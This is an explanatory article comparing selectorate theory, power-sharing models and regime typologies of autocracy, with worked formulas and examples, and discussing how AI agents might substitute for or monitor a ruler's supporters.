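# Selectorate theory compared with power-sharing and control models of authoritarian rule, and what each predicts when AI replaces a ruler's supporters

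## Why rulers depend on other people, and how AI could change that

An autocracy is a government whose leader the population cannot remove through free and fair elections. Autocracies include military juntas, one-party states, absolute monarchies and governments that rig their elections. There were 92 autocracies in 2026, according to *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026). Scholars have rival explanations of how these governments work and how their leaders fall. Selectorate theory starts from how many supporters a ruler must keep and how easily the ruler can replace them. Power-sharing and control models start from promises that nobody can enforce and from who commands armed force. A third tradition sorts autocracies by whether one person, the officer corps or a party runs them. All of these approaches assume that rulers need other people. AI is a reason to re-examine that assumption,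 because it can now do some of the work that rulers used to need people for.

### Work and allegiance

Bashar al-Asad was an eye doctor training in London when his elder brother, who was expected to become Syria's next president, died in a car accident in 1994. Asad became president six years later. He didn't have enough power of his own to govern the country, and his father had spent his last years building a coalition of old comrades-in-arms, business leaders, and officials of the ruling Baath Party to support him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik (2012) treats this as usual for dictators, who rarely have enough resources to keep down a hostile population by themselves. Egorov and Sonin (2026) write in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of the economic research, that "no dictator rules alone".

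Soldiers fight for the ruler and police keep order. Officials carry out decisions, and some collect the taxes that pay for everyone else. Informers and analysts tell the ruler what is happening in the provinces and the barracks. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, adds censors and propagandists to this list. Others, such as a clan elder or a retired general whose old regiment still listens to him, contribute mainly by siding with the ruler when someone else tries to take over the leadership.

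A ruler can need someone's work or need that person not to side with a rival, and either need can exist without the other. If a tax inspector quits, the ruler loses some revenue until a replacement arrives, but a rival would gain little by recruiting one inspector. A retired general does no work the ruler would miss, but he could decide a coup by joining a rival.

Rulers have fallen when supporters stopped doing their work and when supporters withdrew their allegiance. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally of roughly 100,000 people in Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. When promising higher salaries did not help, he ordered the security forces to clear the streets. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped doing its work and refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was a prisoner, and after a summary military trial soldiers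 shot him and his wife. The Roman emperor Nero lost the allegiance of his own bodyguard, the Praetorian Guard. Gunitsky points out that the Guard did not have to kill Nero to bring him down, because abandoning him for a rival was enough.

Rulers often need both work and allegiance from the same person. The commander of the capital's garrison keeps order every day and would also be a plotter's most useful recruit. Gehlbach describes a model in progress, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the dictator's right-hand man works for the dictator but can also try to take the dictator's place through a palace or military coup. It still helps to distinguish the two needs, because a machine can take over someone's work without making that person's allegiance any less important. If software takes over a general's planning, he still has friends in the barracks, and he now also has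 a reason to resent the ruler.

The historical record suggests that allegiance is the more dangerous of the two to lose. Between 1946 and 2008, 316 authoritarian leaders lost power by nonconstitutional means, and Svolik could establish how for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205, more than two-thirds. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers carried them out. Popular uprisings removed 32 leaders, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16.

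These numbers exclude leaders who died naturally or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. They therefore show how rulers are forced out, but little about how likely that is to happen. The categories can also overlap. Svolik gives Ceauşescu's fall as an example of a successful uprising, but it succeeded because the army stopped shooting.

Rulers can protect themselves by choosing subordinates who are too mediocre or too weak to threaten them. But able subordinates serve better, even though they are more dangerous if they turn on the ruler. The literature calls this the loyalty-competence trade-off. According to Gunitsky, rulers who choose loyalty end up with a state that governs badly and cannot handle a crisis. Armed force raises a similar problem, known as the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong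 enough to remove the ruler. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who took power in 1987 by pushing out his predecessor, kept his army small and underequipped.

### Three frameworks

In 2003, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published *The Logic of Political Survival*, the founding book of selectorate theory, to explain why leaders who govern badly so often outlast leaders who govern well. The selectorate (S) is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and leaders draw their supporters from it. The winning coalition (W) is the smallest group of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in power. When W is small relative to S, a supporter who helps bring in a new leader runs a high risk of being left out of the next coalition, and so has good reason to stay with the current one. This readiness to stay is called the loyalty norm. According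 to a talk in the Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, the theory's central result is that as the coalition grows, private rewards become expensive, spending shifts to public goods, and the leader has less money left to use at will.

Svolik's 2012 book examines why some rulers become personal autocrats while others stay first among equals, and why some regimes build councils and parties while others come under military control. It divides the politics of autocracy into two conflicts. The control problem is the conflict between those who rule and the population excluded from power, and the power-sharing problem is the conflict between the ruler and the allies who help govern. Both involve a commitment problem, meaning that a promise fails because nobody can enforce it once one side gains by breaking it. No court has authority over a dictator and his generals, and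 violence is always an option. Allies can therefore hold a ruler to a bargain only by threatening to remove the ruler, and how credible the threat is depends on how much power each side has. In a later model, Carles Boix and Svolik use lambda for the share of a regime's total power that the ruler commands without allies.

In practice the two conflicts affect each other. Kaire studied autocracies that opened their economies and found that about half of them became more repressive afterwards. Party officials and officers feared that a new business class would reduce their influence, and rulers who needed these insiders' support cracked down on the opposition partly to reassure them. Mexico's presidents did this to an opposition they had long tolerated.

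Barbara Geddes made the best-known classification of autocracies in a 1999 article, to explain why authoritarian regimes break down in such different ways. One person controls policy and appointments under personalist rule, the officer corps does under military rule, and a ruling party does under party rule. The classification concerns organisations and their habits more than numbers of supporters, so it is harder to put into an equation but easier to apply to an actual country. It overlaps with the work of Svolik, who treats personalist rule as what remains when power-sharing has failed and a ruler has taken so much power from allies, step by step, that they can no longer threaten a rebellion. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and calls the earlier stage, when allies can still rebel, contested autocracy.

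### Where AI comes in

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and by late 2026 the best of them often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security technologist Bruce Schneier, says an autocrat can use agents to replace subordinates or watch them. The power-sharing models imply a third possibility, that AI can let a ruler do more without anyone's consent.

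Substitution means that AI does work that a human supporter or official used to do, such as auditing tax returns. In April 2026 the Dubai Media Office announced that the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, would move half of its government sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI agents within two years. The first four agents followed in May. According to the Dubai Media Office, they handle tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support. Most of the two years remain, and an office that adopts AI agents may well keep its staff. The people who audit taxes or answer customers' questions are also unlikely to be the ones who decide who rules Abu Dhabi.

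Some jobs do give their holders a chance to turn on the regime, and replacing those people with AI affects both needs at once. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors do not exist, and seemed pleased that they need no salary and that the police will never search their homes. An artificial anchor will also never run onto a live news broadcast with an anti-war sign, as Marina Ovsyannikova did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

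With monitoring, a ruler keeps the people he depends on in their posts and uses AI to watch them. Software can flag when a district official's spending or meetings depart from the usual pattern, so the ruler doesn't have to rely on an informant with interests of his own. This most threatens the kind of officials described in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026), who slow-walk orders, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. China has already tried a similar system, called Zero Trust, which compared records from over 150 state databases and singled out 8,700 officials whom it linked to nepotism or the theft of public money. According to Gunitsky, local governments found the system intolerable and began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it covered. This is only one case, and an old one by the standards of AI, but it suggests that officials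 can have enough power as a group to shut down a system that monitors them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) raises a different difficulty, which is that somebody still has to make the arrest, and that person can shirk, defect or disobey.

An increase in the ruler's own share of power is harder to observe, so this example is invented. Suppose a protest fills the main square of a provincial city. Ordinarily the president would ask the interior minister for police, and the minister could stall or demand something in return. Now suppose software can identify the organisers from phone records and freeze their bank accounts on the president's order. The minister keeps his job and his police, and nobody has spied on him, but the president needs his cooperation less than before. If the ministry runs the software, however, it strengthens the minister instead.

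Rulers who use AI still need some people, at least for now. Engineers must build, maintain and retrain the systems, and a ruler usually cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers the new digital praetorians. Kaire points to the heads of AI firms. In China the state has promoted firms aligned with Xi Jinping's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suspects that business leaders who owe their success to the leader could become an alternative base of support against the established elite, but adds that nobody yet knows how far this goes. If the suspicion is right, AI changes whom the leader depends on, but not necessarily how many people.

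### What a better prediction would consist of

Almost no event could refute the forecast that AI will strengthen dictators. If a ruler survives, the forecast looks correct, and if the ruler falls, someone can always say that the ruler had too little AI. A fair comparison of the frameworks requires predictions that events could refute.

The frameworks should at least predict the direction of change, such as whether power moves from the allies to the ruler or the other way, and whether the population ends up with more public services or fewer. They should also account for timing, because replacing people takes years and those people can see it coming. Officers who expect to be unable to threaten the ruler in five years have a reason to act sooner. A framework could therefore be right about how an automated autocracy would work once it existed, but fail to predict a coup that prevents it from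 forming.

A good prediction also specifies who loses influence. Tax auditors, party secretaries, generals and interior ministers do not all gain or lose influence together, and engineers may gain it while the others lose it. The simplicity of the formal models makes these differences harder to predict. Egorov and Sonin warn that a game between one dictator and one subordinate is a tool for studying a dictatorship, not a description of one, just as a game between an employer and an employee does not describe a firm.

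The last thing to compare with the past is how regimes end. Established autocrats mostly leave office for reasons unrelated to their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke. If AI makes allies harmless, coups should account for well under two-thirds of forced exits, and more rulers should die in office. But Svolik's figures count leaders, and a regime can outlast its leader. Leonid Brezhnev and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another twenty-seven years.

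## Selectorate theory: coalition size and the price of loyalty

In selectorate theory, a ruler stays in office by keeping the support of the winning coalition when rivals compete for it. He can offer less than a rival and still win, because supporters have more reason to trust his promises of future rewards. Most of the theory is about how large this advantage is under different institutions, and therefore how little a ruler can give his supporters and still survive.

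### The bidding contest

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) models the contest as a game that repeats every period. The ruler begins each period with a fixed budget, R. He can spend it on public goods, such as national security or the rule of law, which benefit everyone in the country. He can also spend it on private goods, such as kickbacks and state-granted monopolies, which go only to the people he picks. He keeps whatever he doesn't spend.

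The ruler names his supporters and announces what everyone will get. A challenger then names his own supporters and makes a counter-offer, and all members of the selectorate choose between the two at the same time. The ruler falls only if fewer than W of his supporters stay with him and the challenger has at least W. The cheapest way for a challenger to win is to recruit one member of the ruler's coalition and W − 1 people whom the ruler doesn't pay and who have little to lose. The ruler therefore has to satisfy whichever of his supporters likes him least, and because he pays all of them equally, he has to pay each of them what it takes to keep that person.

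In selectorate theory, a challenger must assemble a full coalition of his own. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjecture that without this requirement, rulers would keep more than W supporters, so that a rival would have to lure away several at once. In practice, a plotter can sometimes succeed just by paralysing the old coalition, as the Praetorian Guard did by deserting Nero.

A challenger who loses gets nothing, so he is willing to promise his backers the entire budget for the first period. But he cannot credibly promise to keep the same backers afterwards. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that every leader prefers some members of the selectorate to others, for reasons such as friendship or ideology, and call these preferences affinities. Everyone knows the sitting ruler's affinities, and his coalition already consists of the people he likes best, but nobody learns the challenger's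 until he takes office. By then he no longer needs the person whose defection brought him to power, and he fills his permanent coalition with the W people he likes best. A supporter considering defection must therefore estimate his chance of being included at W/S.

The challenger faces a commitment problem because he cannot credibly promise to keep a defector in his coalition, even if he sincerely intends to. Defecting therefore means giving up a steady income for one large payment and an uncertain place in the next coalition. The loyalty norm rests on this calculation rather than a sense of duty.

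In the model, the ruler always matches the challenger's best offer and always survives. To explain why some rulers last longer than others, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues have to assume that a ruler can use unspent money to buy support in a crisis. Rulers who can keep their supporters loyal with small payments then last longer because they have more in reserve.

### Separate effects of W and W/S

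The size of the coalition determines whether a ruler spends on cash payments or public goods, because giving each of W supporters one more dollar costs the ruler W dollars. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate this with a leader who has $1,000 and could either divide it among supporters or spend it on a public good worth $20 to each person. Supporters prefer the cash if there are fewer than 50 of them, because each then gets more than $20. With 10 supporters, each would get $100, but with 100, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good.

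The ratio W/S affects how much supporters fear a change of leader. Suppose one country has a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 100, and another has a coalition of 1,000 and a selectorate of 10,000. In both, a defector has a one-in-ten chance of keeping a place in the new leader's coalition. But supporters in the second country get more of their benefits from public goods, which they would still enjoy after losing their place, so they would lose less if excluded. Coalition size therefore affects loyalty by changing both the odds of exclusion and how much a supporter would lose by it.

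If the selectorate grows while the coalition stays the same, supporters become easier to replace and the ruler can spend less on everyone. This gives a dictator a reason to let the whole country vote in elections he has rigged. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of the Soviet Union, where almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to political prominence. The Soviet elite could therefore replace any disloyal supporter. A king who has to choose his supporters from a few noble families has fewer substitutes, so his courtiers can ask for more.

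Rulers prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate. People outside the coalition want the opposite, because they receive only public goods. Supporters also want a small selectorate, but enlarging the coalition both hurts and helps them. Each new member dilutes their private goods, but a larger coalition also weakens the loyalty norm and forces the ruler to spend more. In the published model, dilution matters more while the coalition is small, and the extra spending matters more above a certain size. Members are therefore worst off at an intermediate size, where they could gain from either a purge or an expansion, as long as they kept their own places.

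### A simplified version with private goods only

A simplified version of the model illustrates where the ruler's advantage comes from, but it is not an estimate for any country. The ruler buys only private goods, each worth exactly what it costs, and affinities are too weak to affect any choice except the new leader's choice of coalition. The ruler pays out a total of m each year, so each of the W supporters gets m/W. The discount factor, d, is the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. If d is 0.9, that dollar is worth 90 cents today.

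A supporter who stays gets m/W every year. The value of that income is

(m/W) / (1 − d),

which for d = 0.9 is ten times the yearly payment. A supporter who defects gets an equal share of the whole budget this year. From next year on, the challenger pays out m like any other established ruler, and the defector has a W/S chance of being one of the recipients. The value of defecting is

R/W + [d / (1 − d)] × (W/S) × (m/W).

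The supporter stays if the income from staying is worth at least as much. Multiplying both sides by W(1 − d) and collecting the terms in m gives

m ≥ R(1 − d) / (1 − dW/S).

The condition that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues derive for the full model reduces to this formula if we remove public goods and affinities. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) gives a simpler, one-period version in which a ruler pays each supporter R/S and keeps R(1 − W/S). The table compares the share of revenue that the ruler must pay out.

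| W/S | Repeated game, d = 0.9 | Repeated game, d = 0.5 | One-period game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.10 | 11% | 53% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 13% | 57% | 25% |
| 0.50 | 18% | 67% | 50% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In all three columns the ruler pays more as W/S rises, but the amounts differ widely. Defectors in the one-period game risk losing the challenger's entire reward, so a ruler with a tiny W/S has to pay almost nothing. In the repeated game they are sure of the first payment, so the ruler always has to match at least its value. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut is slightly inconsistent, because the challenger can commit to an amount but not to who will receive it.

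In the published model, this formula holds only when W is no more than about half of S, so the last row is outside its range. Above that, a challenger needs so many backers that the ruler can survive by keeping just enough people to block the challenger. If every member of the selectorate had to agree to a change of leader, the ruler would need to keep only one of them. With a selectorate of 100 and d = 0.9, the published rules imply that he would pay out about 0.1% of revenue, not the 100% in the last row. The 100% figure shows only what happens to the formula when the risk of exclusion disappears.

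Within the valid range, patience (d) affects the ruler's bill more than W/S does. When d is 0.9, moving W/S from 0.01 to 0.5 raises the bill from 10% to 18% of revenue, but lowering d to 0.5 raises it to at least 50%. Patient supporters accept less today because they care about the long run, when the ruler's promise is the better one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same in the full model and point out that much of the literature on cooperation instead treats patience as helpful.

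The illustration does not show the theory's result that mid-sized coalitions are the worst for their members. That result holds only when the ruler buys public goods as well as private ones. With private goods only, and W no more than half of S, each supporter's payment falls as the coalition grows.

### Why time makes loyalty cheaper and illness makes it expensive

The 2002 model assumes that a new leader knows at once which supporters he likes. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, leaders learn this gradually because supporters try to seem likeable. Leaders, in turn, assure all their supporters of their affection until they replace them. A new ruler's supporters therefore fear being dropped by him as well as by a rival, and he has to pay them well. Those who survive the early reshuffles become confident of their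 places, so the ruler can cut their rewards.

Melnick and colleagues give the example of Kim Jong Un, who, about a year after consolidating power, removed the uncle who had helped him get it. In Cuba, two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers were out by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. In the same study's data, public goods and freedoms shrink as leaders stay longer, while private goods take up a larger share of what remains. These changes are small compared with the differences between large and small coalitions.

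An illness can destroy the advantage that a ruler has built up over the years. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2018), in *Political Loyalty and Leader Health*, add the probability, h, that the ruler lives to the next period. If he dies, his successor will reshuffle the coalition, so even a loyal supporter then has only a W/S chance of keeping a place. The chance of keeping it by staying loyal is

h + (1 − h)W/S.

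As h falls towards zero, this approaches the W/S that a challenger offers, and loyalty stops being worth anything extra.

The effect is large in the private-goods illustration. A ruler with W/S of 0.01 and d of 0.9 normally pays out 10% of revenue. If his supporters learn that he has an even chance of dying before next year but will be healthy if he survives, he has to pay out about 55% this year to keep them, which gives him good reason to hide his illness.

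To look for this effect, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classified the causes of death of 1,048 leaders who died within ten years of leaving office, and attributed 446 of the deaths to chronic conditions such as cancer. Colleagues are likely to notice a chronic illness in time to plan, which they can't do with a sudden infection. Leaders close to death from chronic illness were more likely to lose power, especially when they had small coalitions. Economic growth improved under sick leaders, which counts against the explanation that they fall because they govern badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith read this as a sign that sick leaders spend more to hold on to support.

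### When rulers enlarge or shrink the coalition

The basic model takes W and S as given, as Gehlbach and colleagues note. To explain how they change, *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2017) adds coups, mass uprisings and shocks such as illness or an economic downturn. Rulers in this version can purge supporters, democratise, or spend more on private or public goods, depending on which threat they face.

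When the main danger is a revolution, the ruler can give the population more public goods so that it has less to gain from revolt. But in the model, a small coalition and generous public spending don't last long together. A ruler who wants to keep up the spending may have to make himself answerable to more people, which increases W. When the main danger is a coup, the ruler shrinks W by purging disloyal supporters and uses the money he saves to pay the others more. The remaining supporters may accept this because their own shares rise. If both dangers are about equally large, the ruler has to guess which will come first, and the model doesn't clearly predict whether W will grow or shrink.

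When the population revolts, a ruler's supporters can suppress the revolt, stand aside, or remove the ruler themselves to calm the protesters. In 2019, after weeks of protest, regime insiders forced Abdelaziz Bouteflika from office in Algeria and Omar al-Bashir in Sudan.

The threat of revolution doesn't always lead to a larger coalition, even in theory. In an earlier model by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*), rulers can respond by restricting freedom of assembly and information, which would-be rebels need to organise. Whether a ruler does this or buys people off depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from.

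Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tested the predictions about coalition size in two stages. They first estimated how likely a coup, a revolution or any change of leader was in each country and year, using about 7,400 to 7,500 observations from 162 to 164 countries. Their predictors included coalition size, protests, economic growth, time in office and the leader's health. They counted a leader as sick if he would die of a chronic disease within five years. Researchers know this only in hindsight, but people around the leader may well have suspected it. Because nobody chooses to fall ill, illness is closer to a random shock than most other things that weaken a ruler.

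The second stage tested whether these estimated risks predicted changes in coalition size from the year before to two years after, using 7,269 observations. The scale for coalition size runs from 0 to 1. A coup risk ten percentage points higher was associated with a drop of about 0.04 in coalition size, and a revolution risk ten points higher with a rise of about 0.014. Both results were statistically significant and in the predicted direction.

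Actual coups were associated with a drop of about 0.05 in coalition size, and actual revolutions had no clear effect. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith let the effects vary with the coalition's initial size, actual coups no longer had a clear average effect either, but the risk of a coup still did. Mainly mid-sized coalitions shrank in response to coup risk, while small and mid-sized ones expanded in response to revolution risk. This fits their argument that rulers act before a coup or revolution happens, and that the recorded ones are those that rulers failed to prevent.

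One weakness in the evidence is that the first-stage predictors explained only 3% to 6% of the variation in coups, revolutions and leader changes, leaving aside stable differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected a poor fit, because a ruler who can see a coup coming will try to stop it. That is reasonable, but the low figures don't support the theory, because a model that left out the real causes of coups would fit just as poorly.

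The health results also fit the theory only partly. According to the published coefficients, a leader's illness raises the risk of a coup by about six percentage points when the coalition score is 0.5, but by almost nothing when it is 0.2. The theory implies that illness should worry members of small coalitions the most, because they have the most private goods to lose when a ruler dies. The 2018 study did find that illness affected leaders' survival most in small coalitions, but it counted other ways of losing office as well as coups.

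A further problem is that the scale measures political institutions rather than the number of supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built it from V-Dem, a project in which country experts code political institutions as far back as 1789. They averaged four items: the independence of the election authority, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to forming or joining parties, and whether succession is closed to all but a family, the military or a ruling party. A ruler who killed half his generals but left these institutions unchanged would keep the same score. The test is good evidence that the risk of a coup is associated with more closed political institutions, but only indirect evidence that rulers come to depend on fewer people.

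### Counting supporters where no rule chooses the leader

In an election, W and S can be worked out in advance, because the electoral roll lists the selectorate and the voting system determines how many votes a winner needs. Many autocracies have no comparable procedure, or ignore the one they have. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, argue that the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are of doubtful use when formal institutions for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. They conclude that selectorate theory is a crude tool for understanding authoritarian rule.

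Suppose a dictator has 40 generals and three of them overthrow him. Observers could say afterwards that those three belonged to the winning coalition, but nobody could have named them before the coup, and a different three might have carried it out. If observers can identify the coalition only by seeing whose defection brought the ruler down, the claim that rulers fall when they lose their coalition is true by definition.

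Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can reply that they never defined W and S by what a constitution says. In their 2001 article, the winning coalition is the people whose support the leader actually needs. All adults in Saddam Hussein's Iraq could vote, but the coalition was the Republican Guard and Hussein's own clan. In the Congo under King Leopold, it was the Force Publique, the armed force that helped him extract the country's wealth. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues apply the same reasoning to democracies, arguing that India's leaders often needed a few local patrons who could deliver blocs of votes, so the real coalition was smaller than the electoral rules suggested.

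This reply works better for the coalition than for the selectorate. An expert on Iraq could have identified the Republican Guard as part of the coalition in advance. It is much harder to say who had a real chance of joining the next coalition, and the theory does not settle the question. If every adult did, W/S was close to zero and Hussein's supporters were easy to replace. But if any successor would have had to choose among a few hundred officers and clansmen, W/S could have been as high as a half. In the private-goods illustration with d = 0.9, this would raise the amount the ruler must pay supporters from 10% of revenue to 18%.

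The reply also doesn't help with measurement, because the large statistical tests still rely on formal institutions. In 2018 Bueno de Mesquita and Smith acknowledged criticism of their older measures of W and S, but answered that nobody had offered a systematic improvement and that the measures had worked in earlier tests. Clarke and Stone (2006) had already disputed those test results in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, finding that most of the original results disappeared once they controlled properly for democracy. The 2022 scale is continuous and more detailed than the old five-point one, but it still describes rules about parties, elections and succession. It is probably least informative about personal dictatorships, where such rules matter least.

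### Supporters who are all alike

The model treats supporters as interchangeable. Every member of the selectorate has the same tastes and the same weight in the coalition, and the ruler pays every supporter the same amount. The model would give equal weight to a general who commands the tanks around the capital, a provincial postmaster, and an engineer whom nobody else could replace. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable.

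Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, argue that who belongs to a small coalition matters most, and that the theory leaves this out. On the measures in the theory's founding book, China, Vietnam and North Korea had the same W and S for almost the whole period covered, but China and Vietnam grew rapidly after their reforms while North Korea stayed poor.

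Gallagher and Hanson trace China's change of course to the composition of the elite. Deng Xiaoping and his allies brought in provincial officials who gained from market reforms, and these officials became a counterweight to hardliners and the central bureaucracy. The number of people at the top hardly changed, so a theory based only on the size of the elite would not have captured this shift, which altered the lives of hundreds of millions of people.

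Gallagher and Hanson also criticize how the theory treats public goods. The extended model puts schools and roads in the same category as free speech and freedom of assembly, so a ruler can only provide more or less of all of them together. China's rulers provided schools and roads but withheld the freedoms. When state enterprises laid off more than 30 million people between 1997 and 2001, the authorities often paid protesting workers what they were owed and arrested the protest leaders. Selectorate theory could account for this by separating the two kinds of public good, and Gallagher and Hanson note that Bueno de Mesquita did so in a later article with George Downs. But that article explained China's success without using the selectorate or the winning coalition.

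Treating supporters as identical also makes it easy to overlook how they act together. In the model, they hear both offers and then choose simultaneously. They don't have to sound out colleagues who might be informers, and they don't go to prison for backing a losing challenger. Real plotters face both dangers, and a general who would join a coup with nine others may refuse to be the first to suggest it.

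## Power-sharing: promises that only a threat of rebellion can enforce

A ruler has little reason to keep his promises to his generals if each of them waits for another to rebel first. Power-sharing models describe when a ruler's allies can make a credible joint threat to rebel.

Boix and Svolik set out an early version of the best-known model in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2009) and published a revised version in 2013.

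### How the threat works

The ruler holds a share λ of all the power in the country. The rest belongs to notables, such as regional bosses and clan heads, who each have a local following but little national power individually. Governing requires a share of at least k₀. A ruler whose λ is at least k₀ can govern without allies. A weaker ruler recruits allies who together supply the missing k₀ − λ, and promises them part of the benefits of rule, such as revenue, appointments or policies they favour.

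In the 2013 version, the power a ruler needs to survive changes from one period to the next. Call it kₜ. In a calm period kₜ is far below k₀, and the ruler can survive many desertions. In a crisis it may be so close to k₀ that a few desertions finish him. If a fraction x of the allies rebels, the ruler is left with

k₀ − x(k₀ − λ),

and he falls if this is less than kₜ. A rebellion therefore succeeds if

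x > (k₀ − kₜ) / (k₀ − λ).

Suppose k₀ is 0.6 and λ is 0.2, so the allies bring 0.4. If kₜ is 0.5, the rebels need just over a quarter of the allies. If kₜ is 0.3, they need more than three-quarters. A stronger ruler, with a λ of 0.5, survives when kₜ is 0.5 even if every ally deserts him.

An ally who stays receives the promised benefit if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. An ally who rebels receives the challenger's offer if the rebellion succeeds and suffers a penalty if it fails. Each ally wants to be on the winning side, but which side wins depends on what the others do. If all the allies knew kₜ exactly, and it lay between λ and k₀, they could all rebel or all stay, depending on what they expected one another to do, so the model could not predict whether the ruler survives.

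Secrecy removes this ambiguity. Nobody publishes an accurate estimate of how weak the ruler is, so each ally forms his own from rumours and contacts, and each estimate is slightly off. An ally whose estimate is well above k₀ thinks the ruler will fall whatever the allies do, so he rebels. An ally with a somewhat lower estimate knows that some colleagues have probably reached that conclusion, which makes rebelling more attractive to him too. The same reasoning then applies to allies with still lower estimates. Allies with estimates below λ think rebellion is hopeless and stay, which makes staying more attractive to those with slightly higher estimates, and so on upwards. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single tipping point, T. Allies with estimates above T rebel, and those with estimates below it stay.

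In the 2009 version, the allies are unsure about the challenger's offer rather than the ruler's strength, but the same logic again produces a single tipping point.

### A worked example

Keep k₀ at 0.6. The challenger offers each ally 1, the penalty for a failed rebellion is 0.5, and the ruler has promised each ally 0.5. An ally whose estimate is exactly T must be indifferent between staying and rebelling. If p is the chance that a rebellion fails, this means

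0.5p = (1 − p) − 0.5p,

so p is 1/2. An ally whom the ruler has paid joins only if the rebellion is more likely to succeed than to fail. If the ruler has broken his promise, staying is worth nothing, and the condition becomes

0 = (1 − p) − 0.5p,

so p is 2/3. A cheated ally will accept a gamble that is up to twice as likely to fail as to succeed.

The next step is to find T. An ally at the tipping point can't tell whether most of his colleagues have higher or lower estimates than his own. As long as the errors are small, he should regard every level of participation, from nobody to everybody, as equally likely. The chance that too few allies join then equals the fraction the rebellion needs:

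p = (k₀ − T) / (k₀ − λ), so T = k₀ − p(k₀ − λ).

When λ is 0.2, the threshold T is 0.40 if the ruler keeps his promise and 0.33 if he breaks it. We can convert these thresholds into chances of a successful rebellion by assuming that kₜ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Ruler's share of power (λ) | Ruler falls if he keeps his promise | Ruler falls if he breaks it | Difference (percentage points) |
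|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 46.7% | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0.0 |

The percentages in the two middle columns are too high for any real country, because the assumption about kₜ puts it above k₀ in 40% of periods, when the ruler falls even if every ally stays loyal. The last column is more useful because it measures how much the allies can punish a ruler for cheating them. That punishment shrinks steadily as he gains power, because the allies' choice matters only when kₜ lies between λ and k₀, which happens less often as λ rises.

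Whether 6.7 points are enough to make the ruler keep his promise depends on how much he would save by breaking it. Suppose he has promised the allies as a group half of each year's benefits. With λ at 0.2, he keeps the promise only if staying in office beyond this year is worth at least 7.5 times a year's total benefits. With λ at 0.5, it has to be worth at least 30 times a year's total benefits, and few rulers can expect that.

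This comparison assumes that the ruler owes his allies the same amount as he grows stronger. If he instead gives each ally benefits in proportion to the power that ally brings, the amount he owes and the deterrent against cheating shrink together. Office then has to be worth three years' benefits at any λ below 0.6, so a stronger ruler is no more tempted to cheat. The allies still lose, because he owes them less to begin with. Their share is 20% of the benefits when λ is 0.2 and 5% when it is 0.5.

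The allies' threat may also disappear sooner than the table implies. In the 2009 version, Boix and Svolik require that the notables could form a government without the ruler. In the example, they would need 0.6 of all power, which they have only while λ is no more than 0.4. Above 0.4, they might still bring the ruler down in a bad year, but a challenger could not offer them a government.

### What councils, parties and legislatures add

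A threat to punish cheating works badly if the allies can't tell when the ruler has cheated. In the 2009 version, good times bring benefits that the ruler can share, and a crisis leaves him with nothing to share. The ruler knows which has happened, but when no money arrives, his allies can't tell whether there was a crisis or he kept the benefits. If they always accept a crisis as an excuse, he will claim one every year. To deter him, they have to respond to some of these claims by rebelling, which means they will sometimes rebel against a ruler who told the truth.

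A council, a party leadership or a legislature can prevent such needless rebellions. If ministers and generals meet regularly and see the budget, they can tell a crisis from theft. The body's rules also help, because everyone notices when the ruler stops calling meetings or excludes a member. Boix and Svolik conclude that coalitions with such institutions can survive in circumstances that would break up a coalition without them. But the institution only supplies information. Once a ruler is so strong that his allies can no longer threaten him, he can let them read the accounts and still keep the money, or close the council.

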